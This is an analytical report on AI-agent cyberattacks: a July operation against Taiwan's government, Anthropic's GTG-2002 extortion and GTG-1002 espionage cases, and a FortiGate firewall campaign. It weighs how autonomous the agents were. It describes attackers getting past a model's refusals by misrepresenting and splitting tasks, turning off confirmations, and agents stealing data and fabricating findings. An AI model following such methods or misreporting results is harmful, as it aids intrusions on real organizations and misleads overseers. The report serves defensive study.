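Dream told Reuters that it had recovered the agents' "complete operational workspace" but declined to share the data. There are good reasons to refuse, since the archive contains the personal details of thousands of officials and credentials that might still work. But the claim of autonomy depends on the agents' logs, and Dream could in principle let an independent investigator see those with the stolen data removed.

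Becker's background makes his account more credible, but he also has a commercial interest in it. The Taipei Times describes him as a former head of the Israeli military's cyber operations and signals intelligence division, so he presumably knows how a skilled human team works. He is also the chief business officer of Dream, which sells to governments, and he advises governments to assume they face a permanent cyberattack.

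That interest probably makes Dream's claim that the operation was autonomous less reliable than its counts, such as the 85 accounts. Taiwan's government can check that number against its own login records, and a security company that hopes to work for governments would be foolish to invent a number that one of them could disprove. Outsiders cannot check the claim of autonomy in the same way, because it is a judgment about files that only Dream and the attackers are known to have. That claim also attracted far more attention than a report that somebody had guessed 85 weak passwords would have.

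As far as is known, the ministry has not publicly disputed the counts, but that is only weak evidence that they are accurate. A government that says it has dealt with an incident has little reason to discuss how many accounts it lost.

Later official statements have added little. On August 31 a Taiwanese university reposted an alert from the National Information Sharing and Analysis Center, *In response to emerging AI cybersecurity threats and cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It gave all agencies one month to shut down websites they no longer needed, move test and backup systems off the public internet, and isolate or schedule the replacement of equipment too old for security updates. The instruction about test systems matches a weakness in Dream's account, the developers' test interfaces left on a live site. But the alert doesn't mention the July operation, and exposed test systems are common,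 so the match may be a coincidence.

On November 12, Chou Chih-ho, deputy head of the ministry's cybersecurity administration, told reporters that hackers helped by AI had recently hit more than ten companies and exposed about 8 million personal records. He also discussed two government incidents, at a Taipei city engineering office and the foreign ministry's consular bureau, which the agencies had reported in late September and early November. 謝's report includes no comment from him about July. As of early December 2026, neither the ministry nor any outside investigator appears to have published a technical account that would confirm or correct Dream's.

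### The five answers

A person almost certainly chose the first target, a single government portal, because software of this kind needs someone to give it a task. The agents then found many of the later targets themselves, including the 21 connected systems. It is less clear who widened the operation beyond the government. The agents could plausibly have reached the government's technology suppliers and email system by following links and settings, as they had before. A nuclear regulator and at least seven energy companies look more like targets chosen out of an interest in energy. The operator may have asked for them, or the agents may have proposed them in one of their plans.

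The agents chose most of the next steps, and this is the best-supported of the five answers. The system used results to decide what to do when it scored attack chains, moved on from the failed upload and ran research sessions. People wrote or at least adopted the scoring rule, so they influenced these choices in advance, but they could not have known which chains would score highest.

It is unknown whether anyone approved new stages. Accounts of the archive mention no approval points, and Dream's description implies that there were none. But the operation ran in 12 waves, so a person could have read the results and started the next wave during any of the 11 gaps. If the waves were evenly spaced, the operator would have needed to check in about every eight hours. Approvals given that way might leave no trace except a restarted program. A log showing that the end of one wave automatically triggered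 the next would be strong evidence that no one approved each wave, but accounts of the archive don't describe one.

The agent frameworks ran most of the commands. If the ministry meant that people worked by hand during the four days, those people also ran some commands, but no one has published an estimate of how many.

The agents also corrected most of the technical errors, discarding seven false findings and working around at least one failure. If the attackers overcame the model's refusals once, in the instructions they wrote before July 1, the agents could have run alone afterward. But if the model refused halfway through and somebody had to reword the request, the operation depended on a person being available.

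Based on these answers, the operation was largely autonomous once it had started, but full autonomy remains unproven. On the scale in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, it would be L3 if the operator was watching and ready to stop it, and L4 if the operator left it alone and read the results later. The decisions made during the operation would look much the same in the archive either way.

### Who was behind it

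Nobody has publicly attributed the operation to a named group or a state. OODA Loop notes that Dream did not name an actor, and the ministry's statement did not mention China. Several headlines nevertheless call the hackers Chinese or China-linked. The main public evidence for a Chinese link is that the attackers' internal documents were in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, while Taiwan uses Traditional Chinese. Experts told CNN that this made it highly probable that the instigator, "whether public or private", had a link to China.

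Language is weaker evidence here than it would be in an ordinary break-in, because agents wrote much of the text in this workspace and a language model writes in whatever language its instructions call for. An operator who couldn't read Chinese could still produce hundreds of pages of fluent Chinese notes. Instructions that the operator typed personally would be stronger evidence, especially if they contained slang or typing errors, but CNN refers only to "internal documents" and the Taipei Times to "internal communications", terms that don't specify whether a person or an agent wrote them. The use of Simplified Chinese also doesn't identify an employer, or even a country, since Singapore uses it too.

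The targets fit a state intelligence service. The attackers took personnel records and the keys to government applications, and they scanned a nuclear regulator. No ransom demand has been reported. China also has an obvious interest in Taiwan. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on key infrastructure in 2025, according to Blanchard and Satter. Most of these must have been scans and failed attempts, although the Taipei Times calls them "cyberbreaches". The count shows that Taiwan's government sees China as a constant attacker, but it isn't evidence of who carried out the four-day operation in July.

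A private contractor working for a state agency would fit about as well, because it would go after the same information. The attackers left their entire workspace where a foreign company could find it, and that carelessness may point slightly toward a contractor, although government hackers make such mistakes too. Criminals acting for themselves are harder to rule out than the choice of targets suggests, because stolen staff records have buyers. In November, somebody was offering what they said were the details of about 46,000 employees of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

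The remaining possibility is that someone else planted the Chinese text to incriminate China. AI makes this easier, for the reason already given, and a forger would want investigators to find an exposed archive. But a forger would also have had to carry out a real intrusion, and could have planted much clearer evidence against China than Chinese text in some documents. No published evidence points to a forgery. The operator was most likely linked to China, but the evidence doesn't show whether they worked for the state, for a contractor or alone.

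China's Taiwan Affairs Office, which handles Beijing's policy toward the island, had not responded to Reuters when the first reports appeared. CNN also asked China's foreign ministry and Cyberspace Administration for comment, and its article includes no reply from either.

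## Two campaigns in which people directed the AI closely

Nobody outside the operation knows whether a person supervised the agents in Taiwan between waves. The human role is clearer in two earlier campaigns. In 2025, a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from hospitals, government bodies and other organizations and to extort money from them. In early 2026, an attacker with modest skills used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls. Both campaigns reached more organizations than the Taiwan operation, and in both a person made many more of the decisions.

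### The extortion campaign of 2025

The main source for the first case is Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025). Anthropic tracks the criminal as GTG-2002 and calls the method "vibe hacking", meaning the use of a coding agent to attack a victim's network. The name plays on "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and a model writes it.

The usual figure of at least 17 victims, in government, health care, the emergency services and religious institutions, is best read as the number of organizations attacked. Anthropic wrote in its full report that the campaign was "potentially affecting" at least 17 organizations, and in a shorter announcement that the criminal "targeted" them. The Japan Times (2025) went further, writing that the scheme had "impacted" 17 organizations. Some certainly lost data, since Anthropic describes records stolen from a defense contractor,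 health care providers and a financial institution.

The attacks probably took place within a month around May or June. The August report places them in "just the last month", which a reader would take to mean July and August, but Anthropic later dated its findings to June.

The criminal gave Claude Code a standing instruction file, which supplied the same background to every session. It set out preferred methods and rules for which targets to put first, and it misrepresented the purpose of the work. The agent then took part in every stage:

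- **Survey.** It scanned thousands of the remote-access points that employees use to reach their organizations' networks, and sorted the results by country and type of technology.
- **Access and lateral movement.** It searched networks for the most important servers, extracted passwords and advised the criminal on how to get further in.
- **Malware.** It disguised malicious programs as ordinary software. When a disguise failed, it came up with others.
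- **Theft.** It copied and sorted Social Security numbers, bank details, medical records and export-controlled documents.
- **Extortion.** It worked out what to demand and wrote the ransom notes.

Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", OODA Loop reported. This is accurate in that Claude worked on every stage, but readers could easily take it to mean that the criminal was absent.

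### How the criminal set the ransoms

The criminal threatened to publish what the agent had stolen, instead of encrypting victims' files and selling the key, as ransomware criminals usually do. He or she demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin in the ransom notes, although Anthropic also writes that demands occasionally went higher.

Claude Code based the amounts on the victims' own financial records. The notes included exact financial figures and employee counts, cited regulations for the victim's industry, and set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, with penalties for delay. Anthropic says Claude Code calculated "optimal" amounts, which is probably an overstatement. A model can read a charity's accounts and suggest a sum the charity could afford, but that sum isn't necessarily the most profitable. Anthropic doesn't report how the agent arrived at the figures or whether anyone paid.

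The agent also wrote what it called profit plans, which compared ways of making money from one theft, such as blackmailing the organization, selling the data to other criminals or threatening individuals named in the data. Anthropic published a reconstruction of one plan, for an organization with donors. It lists the organization's budget, cash and endowment, estimates the chance that direct extortion would succeed and recommends starting with the organization itself. The plans gave the criminal options to choose from, so the criminal probably made the final decision on how to use the data.

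### Where the criminal stayed in charge

Anthropic's statements about who controlled the campaign seem at first to conflict. In August 2025, it wrote that Claude had made "both tactical and strategic decisions", including which data to take. In November, contrasting the campaign with a newer espionage case, it wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop directing operations".

Its reconstructions of the agent's working notes suggest how both could be true. In one, the criminal has dropped several commercial targets and is focusing mainly on a government financial institution. The requests that follow are specific: repair a broken tool, extract a password database, find the financial systems, obtain citizens' records. Someone was reading the results and deciding what to ask for next. Within each request, the agent had a lot of freedom. In another reconstruction, the criminal has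 turned off confirmations, so the agent doesn't have to ask before it acts, and has told it to go on to the next victim when it finishes with one.

The criminal therefore seems to have kept control by giving frequent instructions rather than by approving commands. This reading depends on Anthropic's paraphrases, because the company published simulated examples instead of the original notes. It shared technical indicators with partners and authorities but published none with the case, so outsiders can't check how often the criminal stepped in.

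### The firewall campaign of 2026

The second case has better public evidence. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes a Russian-speaking attacker who gained access to more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, 2026. Amazon's researchers think the attacker was one person or a small group, probably motivated by money. They found the attacker's tools, plans and victim files on a publicly accessible server, and they published two of the attacker's network addresses.

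A FortiGate is a firewall, a device between an organization's network and the internet that blocks unwanted traffic. Many also let employees log in from outside. The attacker got in through management pages that the owners had left open to the internet with weak or reused passwords and no second login check, much as in Taiwan. The attacker did not use any flaw in the devices. Each device's settings contained more passwords and a map of the network behind it.

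With those, the attacker entered some of the internal networks, copied complete password databases from several organizations and targeted their backup servers. Criminals often target backups before they encrypt a victim's files, because a victim with working backups has less reason to pay a ransom. Amazon did not report that the attacker encrypted anything.

The AI mainly wrote software and gave advice. It produced so many scripts for scanning, reading the stolen settings and collecting the results that Amazon would normally have suspected a well-funded team. It also wrote attack plans with step-by-step instructions, time estimates and expected success rates, and some of the plans referred to academic research on AI hacking agents. The attacker used at least two commercial AI providers, one for most of the work and a second for help moving around inside a particular network. Once, the attacker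 gave a model the full layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach the remaining systems.

### Which models, and how much they did alone

Amazon did not name the models, as The Hacker News (2026) pointed out. The names come from a separate analysis of an exposed server with about 1,400 files. CyberInsider, which summarizes that analysis, writes that the server belonged to what "appears to be the same" campaign and that the attacker's software sent data to DeepSeek and Claude. Folders labeled "claude" held saved prompts and the results of tasks. This is better evidence of which models the attacker used than a product name alone, though it wouldn't show whether a reseller had substituted another model.

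The files also show that the attacker automated part of the work rather than simply following a chatbot's advice. *AI Autopsy* (Williams, 2026) describes two programs that the attacker built. CHECKER2 connected to victims' networks in parallel and surveyed them. ARXON passed the results to the models and got back attack plans. The attacker was still using a publicly available tool in December 2025 and replaced it with ARXON within eight weeks.

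One CHECKER2 log covers 2,516 targets in 106 countries, around four times the number of devices Amazon counted. Williams calls them potential targets, which would explain the difference. But CyberInsider writes that the program used each target's stolen firewall settings as input. If so, the attacker had either broken into more devices than Amazon counted or obtained some of the settings elsewhere.

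A settings file gave the coding agent advance permission to run several hacking tools. Williams writes that in some instances it could use them on a victim's network without a person approving each command. The file doesn't show how often the agent did so. Amazon's researchers describe an attacker who got accurate commands from a model but struggled when the network didn't match the plan, which suggests that the attacker still ran many of the commands personally.

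Nick Harris, a security chief whom Williams interviewed, calls the campaign "standard automation via custom tooling", not an AI-generated attack. That description fits the scanning and password guessing, which scripts could do once a model had written them. It fits the later stages less well, because the models then read about a particular network and proposed what to do in it.

### What happened at well-defended targets

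The attacker mostly failed when the simplest methods didn't work. The attacker's notes list services that the owners had already patched, connections they had closed, and flaws that didn't apply to the version in use. The final assessment of one organization the attacker had already entered was that its main systems were "well-protected". The attacker usually gave up and looked for an easier victim.

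Amazon's researchers attributed this to the attacker's limited skill. The attacker couldn't adapt an attack program, work out why an attempt had failed or think of another approach when the standard ones didn't work. Asking a model for a new plan evidently didn't make up for that. The Taiwan system could research other techniques, but it too got in by simple methods, so it isn't clear that it would have done much better against these networks.

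### Why the number of victims does not measure autonomy

The firewall campaign had the most victims of the three operations described so far, but it was probably the least autonomous. In CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says*, Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, highlights how AI let the attacker work at scale. But most of that scale came from repeatedly trying common passwords on exposed devices, which an ordinary script can do.

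Suppose a script tries the same ten passwords on the timetable pages of 5,000 bus companies and gets into 200 of them. The script makes no choices, whereas the agents in the earlier example made many while breaking into only one bus company.

Another campaign against the same type of device reached a much larger scale using scripts and people. *FBI, Secret Service add to warnings of FortiBleed credential stealing campaign* (Greig, 2026) reports that attackers compromised more than 86,000 Fortinet devices in 194 countries, over 140 times the 600 in Amazon's case. They used automated scripts to find devices and collect passwords, and an internal file listed more than 20 human affiliates with defined roles. The group also spent heavily on AI tools, but nothing in the account suggests that AI agents ran the campaign.

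The count also depends on whether it measures firewalls or organizations. Some of the 600 firewalls belonged to the same organization, which lowers the number of organizations. Others seem to have belonged to companies that manage networks for several clients, so one device could expose many organizations. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalog of 487 AI agent incidents, avoids this problem by giving each campaign one record, however many victims it has. It records autonomy separately.

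Kumar and colleagues warn against concluding from their data that autonomy goes with harm. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, real harm occurred in 8 percent of those where a person had to approve the agent's actions and 54 percent of those where the agent was fully autonomous. But the group with approvals consists almost entirely of researchers' demonstrations and reported vulnerabilities, which rarely hurt anyone, while the fully autonomous group includes many more real attacks and accidents.

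Autonomy can still increase scale, because a person's time is limited. One criminal attacking 17 organizations in a month would have to start on a new one about every two days, and much of the work, including the ransom notes, was specific to each victim. The number of victims per hour of human attention would be a more useful measure than the number of victims alone, but neither Anthropic nor Amazon has published how many hours the attackers spent.

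### The five answers for each campaign

| Question | Extortion campaign, 2025 | Firewall campaign, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the target? | The criminal set priorities and chose a main focus from what the scans found | Scripts found exposed devices anywhere; the attacker decided when to move on |
| Who chose the next step? | The criminal made specific requests; the agent chose methods and some of the data to take | Models proposed plans; the attacker tried to follow them |
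| Who approved each new stage? | Probably the criminal, by making the next request | Probably the attacker, at least inside victims' networks |
| Who ran the commands? | Mostly Claude Code | The attacker and scripts, with a coding agent allowed to run some tools |
| Who corrected errors? | Both: the agent replaced failed disguises, and the criminal asked for repairs to tools | Often nobody; the attacker gave up and tried another victim |

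The answers on approval are the least certain. Neither Anthropic nor Amazon describes a formal approval point, and both attackers had let an agent run at least some commands without asking for permission. The evidence for close direction is that a person kept returning with new requests. If the agents had nothing to do between requests, this would have had much the same effect as an approval point.

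## The espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

The attackers, whom Anthropic calls GTG-1002, set up their software to stop at certain points and wait for a person, while AI agents did nearly all the hands-on work in between. The level of human involvement therefore falls between that of the extortion case, in which a criminal kept giving new instructions, and that of the Taiwan operation, in which nobody is known to have approved anything.

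Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. The attackers targeted about 30 organizations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They broke into a handful. Anthropic did not name any of the targets. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reported as many as four successful intrusions and said the US government was not among the victims.

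Some later accounts overstated the campaign's size or its focus on the United States. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by saying that the group breached at least 30 organizations, but that was the number it targeted. *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, Lee's article for the security training organization SANS Institute, refers to about 30 US targets. But Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, had told Congress that the targets were foreign governments and global companies.

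According to Graham's testimony in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), one of Anthropic's automated systems flagged the activity within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Staff then investigated for ten days and banned accounts as they found them. When a congressman asked why detection had taken two weeks, Graham answered that the attackers had worked hard to avoid it, for example by routing their traffic through a private network that hid its origin.

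### How the attackers divided the work

The attackers wrote a coordinating program that ran many copies of Claude Code. After an operator entered a target, Claude broke the attack into technical tasks, such as scanning a system or testing a password. Sub-agents that also ran on Claude carried out these tasks. The program recorded progress, combined the results and moved the operation from one phase to the next. The operators got Claude to cooperate by misrepresenting the work and splitting it into pieces that looked harmless on their own.

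It is hard to tell how much of the planning Claude did. Anthropic first describes it as an "orchestration system" that divided up the attack, then as an "execution engine" inside a larger system whose own logic managed the phases. Both descriptions can be true if people programmed the order of the phases and Claude worked out the tasks within each one.

The sub-agents reached their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to other software. The attackers set up separate connections for controlling a browser, running commands on a remote machine, analyzing code and confirming that an attack had worked. Most of the tools were free and routinely used by security testers, such as network scanners and password crackers.

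Jacob Klein of Anthropic told CyberScoop that building this framework was the hardest part of the operation and took the most human work. Once it existed, an operator could enter a target and click a button.

### The six phases

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. They must have overlapped in practice, because the agents worked on several targets at once.

The first phase was choosing targets, and people did almost all of it. They picked the organizations and entered them into the program.

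In the second phase, Claude cataloged each target's systems, studied how people logged in and looked for possible weaknesses, keeping a separate record for each organization. At one organization the attackers broke into, it mapped the entire internal network and identified the most valuable systems, including databases. Nobody guided the search, but according to Klein, Claude then sent back its list and waited for a person to review it before continuing.

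The third phase was finding a way in, and Anthropic gives an example. Claude scanned the target and found a flaw that let an outsider make the victim's server send requests on the outsider's behalf. It researched the flaw, wrote an attack program, tested it and wrote a report. An operator read the report and approved the attack after Claude's test had shown that the flaw could be exploited. Claude then broke in and began listing the services inside. Claude's part took one to four hours, and the operator's took two to ten minutes.

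The fourth phase covered credential theft and lateral movement. With an operator's authorization, Claude collected passwords and certificates from the victim's systems, tried them elsewhere in the network and determined which systems each one gave access to. Anthropic says in its overview that people authorized the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement, but in its account of this phase it says they reviewed the credentials and authorized access only when it involved "particularly sensitive systems". On the second description, Claude could move among a victim's other systems without asking.

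The fifth phase was data theft, in which Anthropic says Claude had the most autonomy. In the second example sequence, Claude logged in to a database with a stolen password, extracted account details and identified the accounts with the most privileges. It created a hidden account so that the attackers could return, then downloaded the results, sorted them by intelligence value and wrote a summary. This took two to six hours. An operator spent five to twenty minutes reading the summary and approving the final selection of data to steal.

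By then, Claude had created the hidden account and downloaded the data. Anthropic writes that the download went to a "local system". If that means one of the attackers' machines, the theft was complete before anyone approved it, and the operator decided only what to keep.

The sixth phase, documentation, went on throughout the campaign and needed no approval. Claude kept files on the services it had found, the credentials and data it had taken, and the methods it had used. These files let one operator take over from another, or resume an attack after a break, without reconstructing what had happened. Anthropic also saw signs that the group handed its access to other teams once it had the intelligence it wanted.

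According to Anthropic's overview, people approved three things: the attack itself, the use of stolen credentials and the data to take. Anthropic's shorter announcement estimated "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". This estimate is probably per target, because Anthropic often uses "campaign" for the work against a single target. Lee took it to cover the whole operation, but that can't be right if people entered around 30 targets and reviewed the survey of each. If the attacks on ten targets had reached every decision point, the operators would have made 40 to 60 decisions on those ten alone.

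### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

The most quoted figure from the case is that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. In its full report, Anthropic applied the figure to "tactical work", apparently meaning hands-on steps such as scanning and testing passwords rather than choosing targets and approving stages. It put the human share at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". Anthropic based these estimates on the operation's pace, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but did not publish the calculation or define a unit of work.

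The company has since used the same figure for several other quantities. In the announcement, it was 80 to 90 percent of "the campaign". In Graham's spoken testimony, it was a share of the work that had previously required people. In his written testimony, it was a share of the campaign's tasks, and in the remaining 10 to 20 percent, operators reviewed Claude's output or directed it. The written version is the clearest, because an investigator could at least count tasks.

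The two worked sequences allow a rough check of the published range. In the first, Anthropic lists 14 actions by Claude and two by the operator, so Claude performed 88 percent of them. In the second, it lists nine and two, or 82 percent for Claude. Both results fall within the range. That may be a coincidence, and the result depends on how finely one divides the work, since "scans the target" could count as one action or as thousands. Still, a simple count of steps can produce a figure of this size.

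The same sequences also give times, which lead to a different answer. In the first sequence, the operator took two to ten minutes and Claude took one to four hours, so the human share of the time was between about 1 percent (2 minutes of 242) and about 14 percent (10 minutes of 70).

| Worked sequence | Claude's time | Operator's time | Human share of time | Human share of listed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
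| Breaking in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 1–14% | 12% |
| Stealing from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1–14% | 18% |

One end of each range assumes the shortest reviews and the longest agent runs, and the other assumes the longest reviews and the shortest runs. If longer reviews instead went with longer runs, the operator accounted for 3 to 5 percent of the time.

The two measures differ because a person's three-minute review can count as one task, just like an agent's hour-long scan. Neither measures how much a decision mattered. An operator who spent two minutes reading a report and then refused to continue would have ended the attack on the targeted organization.

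Both measures also leave out the work of building the framework. Nobody has published how long that took, but including it could raise the human share considerably. Suppose one programmer spent four weeks on it, or 160 hours. Suppose also that the agents ran both sequences against all 30 targets at the slowest speed, which would take 300 hours, and that the operators spent half an hour on each target, or 15 hours in all. People would then have supplied 175 of 475 hours, or 37 percent. That share would fall each time the group used the framework again.

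Graham and Klein both also estimated that one operator with Claude did the work of a team of about ten, which may describe the attackers' gain better. Graham called this estimate preliminary. The times in the worked sequences make it plausible, because if agents run for four hours on ten minutes of a person's attention, one person could in theory keep 24 such jobs going.

### How fast the campaign was

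When Anthropic announced the case on November 13, it wrote that the AI had made thousands of requests per second at its peak. The next day it corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", a rate roughly a thousand times lower. Lee still used the original figure in his article on the December 17 congressional hearing.

Even the corrected rate partly reflects how many agents were working. Ten sub-agents each making one request every three seconds would together make more than three per second, though none would be especially fast.

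Anthropic offers a second argument that Claude was working on its own. Claude took in far more data than it produced, which suggests that it was analyzing stolen information instead of writing explanations for a person to read. But somebody who pasted in a long file and asked for a one-line summary would create the same imbalance. Records of the commands Claude issued would be much stronger evidence, and Anthropic presumably has them.

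Anthropic published no times for a human team doing the same tasks. It said only that Claude surveyed the targets in a fraction of the time human hackers would have needed. Lee argues that AI-driven attacks are 47 times faster than human ones and now move through networks in seconds, but he bases this on tests of other systems. Claude's part in each of Anthropic's two sequences took hours.

The attackers' working hours may also indicate how autonomous the agents were. Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly operated from nine to six and took weekends off, and Graham told Congress that it observed lunch breaks. Both offered this as evidence of a link to China. If the agents' requests followed the same schedule, the agents largely stopped outside those hours, and the operation depended on its operators more than the headline percentage suggests. If only the operators' own messages followed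 it, the agents may have worked through the night. Neither Klein nor Graham said which was the case. Each worked sequence would fit within a single working day.

### False findings and the need to check them

Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, or presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude might say it had entered an internal system when it hadn't, and that such exaggeration made human review necessary.

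Klein also described what the operators typed at the approval points. Some messages told Claude to continue or stop. Another was "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?" Asking the model is a weak check, because a model that has invented a password can also wrongly confirm that it is real. Trying the password is a better test, and separate agents did this kind of checking in the Taiwan operation ten months later.

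Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the operators had to spend extra time carefully validating all of Claude's claimed results. This is hard to reconcile with reviews of two to ten minutes, because nobody can verify several hours of scanning in two minutes. Either the times in the worked sequences leave out much of the checking, in which case humans did more of the work than those times imply, or the operators checked only the results they intended to use.

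Anthropic calls the false findings an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. If Klein is right about why people reviewed the work, the approval points existed at least partly to catch mistakes. Attackers with a more reliable model or better automatic checks would have less reason to keep the approval points.

### The dispute over the evidence

Critics objected first to the lack of technical detail. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise and that security products could already detect the techniques it described. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted the consultant Kostas T, who judged the report "90% Flex 10% Value". It also quoted a specialist writing as djnn, who complained that little in the report was verifiable. Anthropic had not named any of the attackers' tools, for example, or explained how a security team could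 recognize an AI agent in its network.

Klein replied in his CyberScoop interview that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with the company. Graham later said these partners included other leading AI developers. People and organizations without such agreements still cannot check the report.

Indicators such as an address or a file might have tied the intrusions to a known group, but they would also have settled less than some critics implied, because they could not have shown whether a person or an agent chose the next step. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks. She asked for examples of prompts and failures, and figures for how often people had to step in, which would have been more useful on that point. Klein's interviews and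 Graham's testimony provided some of this information, but Anthropic does not appear to have published any logs.

Anthropic had direct evidence of what the AI did but kept most of it private. An October 2025 report by the security company Volexity, on another group with suspected links to China, did include indicators, according to The Stack. But Volexity had no access to a model provider's records, so it had to infer the use of language models from the group's nonsensical decisions, its pace and the variety of its attacks.

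### Who was behind it

In November 2025, Anthropic said with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had run the campaign, but it gave no evidence for this in its full report. Klein later told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that it chose targets China's Ministry of State Security would have wanted. He said he couldn't disclose everything. Graham pointed to technical evidence from the network the attackers used to hide their traffic.

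Both men also said the group had stopped work for a Chinese holiday, but neither named it. Office hours and holidays are weak evidence of state sponsorship, because they would fit any Chinese employer and an attacker could imitate them. The overlap in infrastructure is probably the strongest evidence, but outsiders can't examine it. The Debrief reported that China's Foreign Ministry called the claim an "accusation made without evidence".

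Other doubts concerned the choice of model. The security researcher known as The Grugq asked why Chinese hackers would need Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it would make more sense for a state-sponsored group to build something in-house, where no American company could watch it. She suggested the attackers wanted Washington to see what they could do.

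Graham's simpler explanation was that Claude was among the best models available and that US limits on chip exports had held Chinese models back. This fits the rest of the case better than Saade's explanation, because a group that wanted attention would have had little reason to hide the source of its traffic or divide the work among many accounts.

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic called the case "a suspected state-sponsored campaign". This is weaker than the "high confidence" it expressed in 2025, but it probably isn't a retraction. Anthropic mentioned no new evidence or doubts about the original finding, and it also introduced the other actors in the report as "suspected state-sponsored groups".

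### Whether Anthropic had a motive to exaggerate

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. He told US senator Chris Murphy, who had reacted to the report with alarm, that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him. The security researcher Daniel Card called the affair a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Semafor also treated the disclosure as a form of marketing, and noted research suggesting that vague or repeated disclosures can make the public skeptical.

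Anthropic had something to gain from disclosing the campaign. It sells Claude to security teams, and it advised them in the report to try AI for defense. Graham also cited the case in Congress to argue for keeping advanced chips from China, a policy that would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. He argued that Anthropic caught the attackers only because they had to use an American model.

However, the attackers misused Anthropic's own closed model, which makes the case a poor example for a campaign against open models. Anthropic also reported facts that weakened its headline claim, including the false findings, the human approvals and the small number of successful intrusions. Graham repeated the main claims under oath. LeCun also had an interest in the dispute, because Meta had released open models.

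### Whether the result justified the effort

At most four of about 30 attempts succeeded, a rate of no more than roughly 13 percent. Heise online reported that Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get AI models to do things nobody else can get them to do. Saade accepted that Claude gave the attackers speed and scale, but asked whether that was enough for hackers to prefer language models to other kinds of automation.

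Nobody knows how a human team would have done against the same organizations, so the success rate alone doesn't show that the AI performed badly. Even a low rate can justify the effort if each attempt takes an operator only a few minutes, but the group also had to build the framework first, and it lost its Claude accounts within weeks. Whether the campaign was worthwhile for the attackers depends mostly on what they took from the organizations they entered. Anthropic has said little about that beyond calling the organizations high-value targets.

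Graham acknowledged that the campaign produced no new attack techniques. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, argued in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that critics who dwell on this are missing the point. He called the attacks trivial and said he was worried by how much the AI coordinated them. But Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, described the operation as "a hybrid model" and thought that existing frameworks and scripts could have been similarly efficient.

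Mitrokotsa's description is close to what Anthropic's staff said when reporters pressed them. The company had announced the first large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention", but Klein told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) has better wording than either in its title, which calls the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous".

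Mitrokotsa's claim about scripts is harder to accept in full. A script can scan a network or try a list of passwords, but it can't easily read an unfamiliar database and decide which records a spy would want. The strongest evidence against dismissing the case came in September 2026, when Anthropic wrote that the operating model it had documented in this campaign had "now proliferated across every class of actors we investigated", from state services to individuals. Some of these actors used public frameworks that do much of what GTG-1002 had to build for itself. Attackers probably wouldn't keep adopting a method that gave them nothing, although this evidence too is Anthropic's own account.

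The same report lists "GTG-10002" among the groups that built their own attack frameworks and says the company had reported on it before. This is almost certainly GTG-1002 with a digit added, since the other cyber groups in the report also have five-digit numbers.

### The five answers

People set the targets. An operator entered each organization, and Claude then found the systems to attack within it.

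Claude chose most of the next steps inside each phase, such as which services to examine and where to try a stolen password. The program, which people had written, probably set the order of the phases.

People approved the main new stages of the campaign, which is its clearest difference from Dream's account of the Taiwan operation. The evidence for this is good because the operators gave their approvals to Claude, and Anthropic could read them. But in the worked sequences, Claude tested the attack before one approval and downloaded the data before another, so the operators had less control than "approval" suggests. On the scale in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, the campaign falls between L2 and L3, like the bus company theft.

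Claude Code ran nearly all the commands, using the tools that the attackers had connected to it.

Operators caught and questioned at least some of Claude's false claims. Claude adjusted its later steps based on what it found, but Anthropic gives no figures for how often Claude recovered from a failed command without help.

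## The break-ins at Mexican government agencies, December 2025 to February 2026

Of the earlier intrusions, the break-ins in Mexico are the most similar to the Taiwan operation in their target, because both attackers set out to collect data from one country's government. They are also better documented than the GTG-1002 campaign, because the attacker left conversations with Claude on exposed servers, and investigators could read what a person had asked for and what the agent did next.

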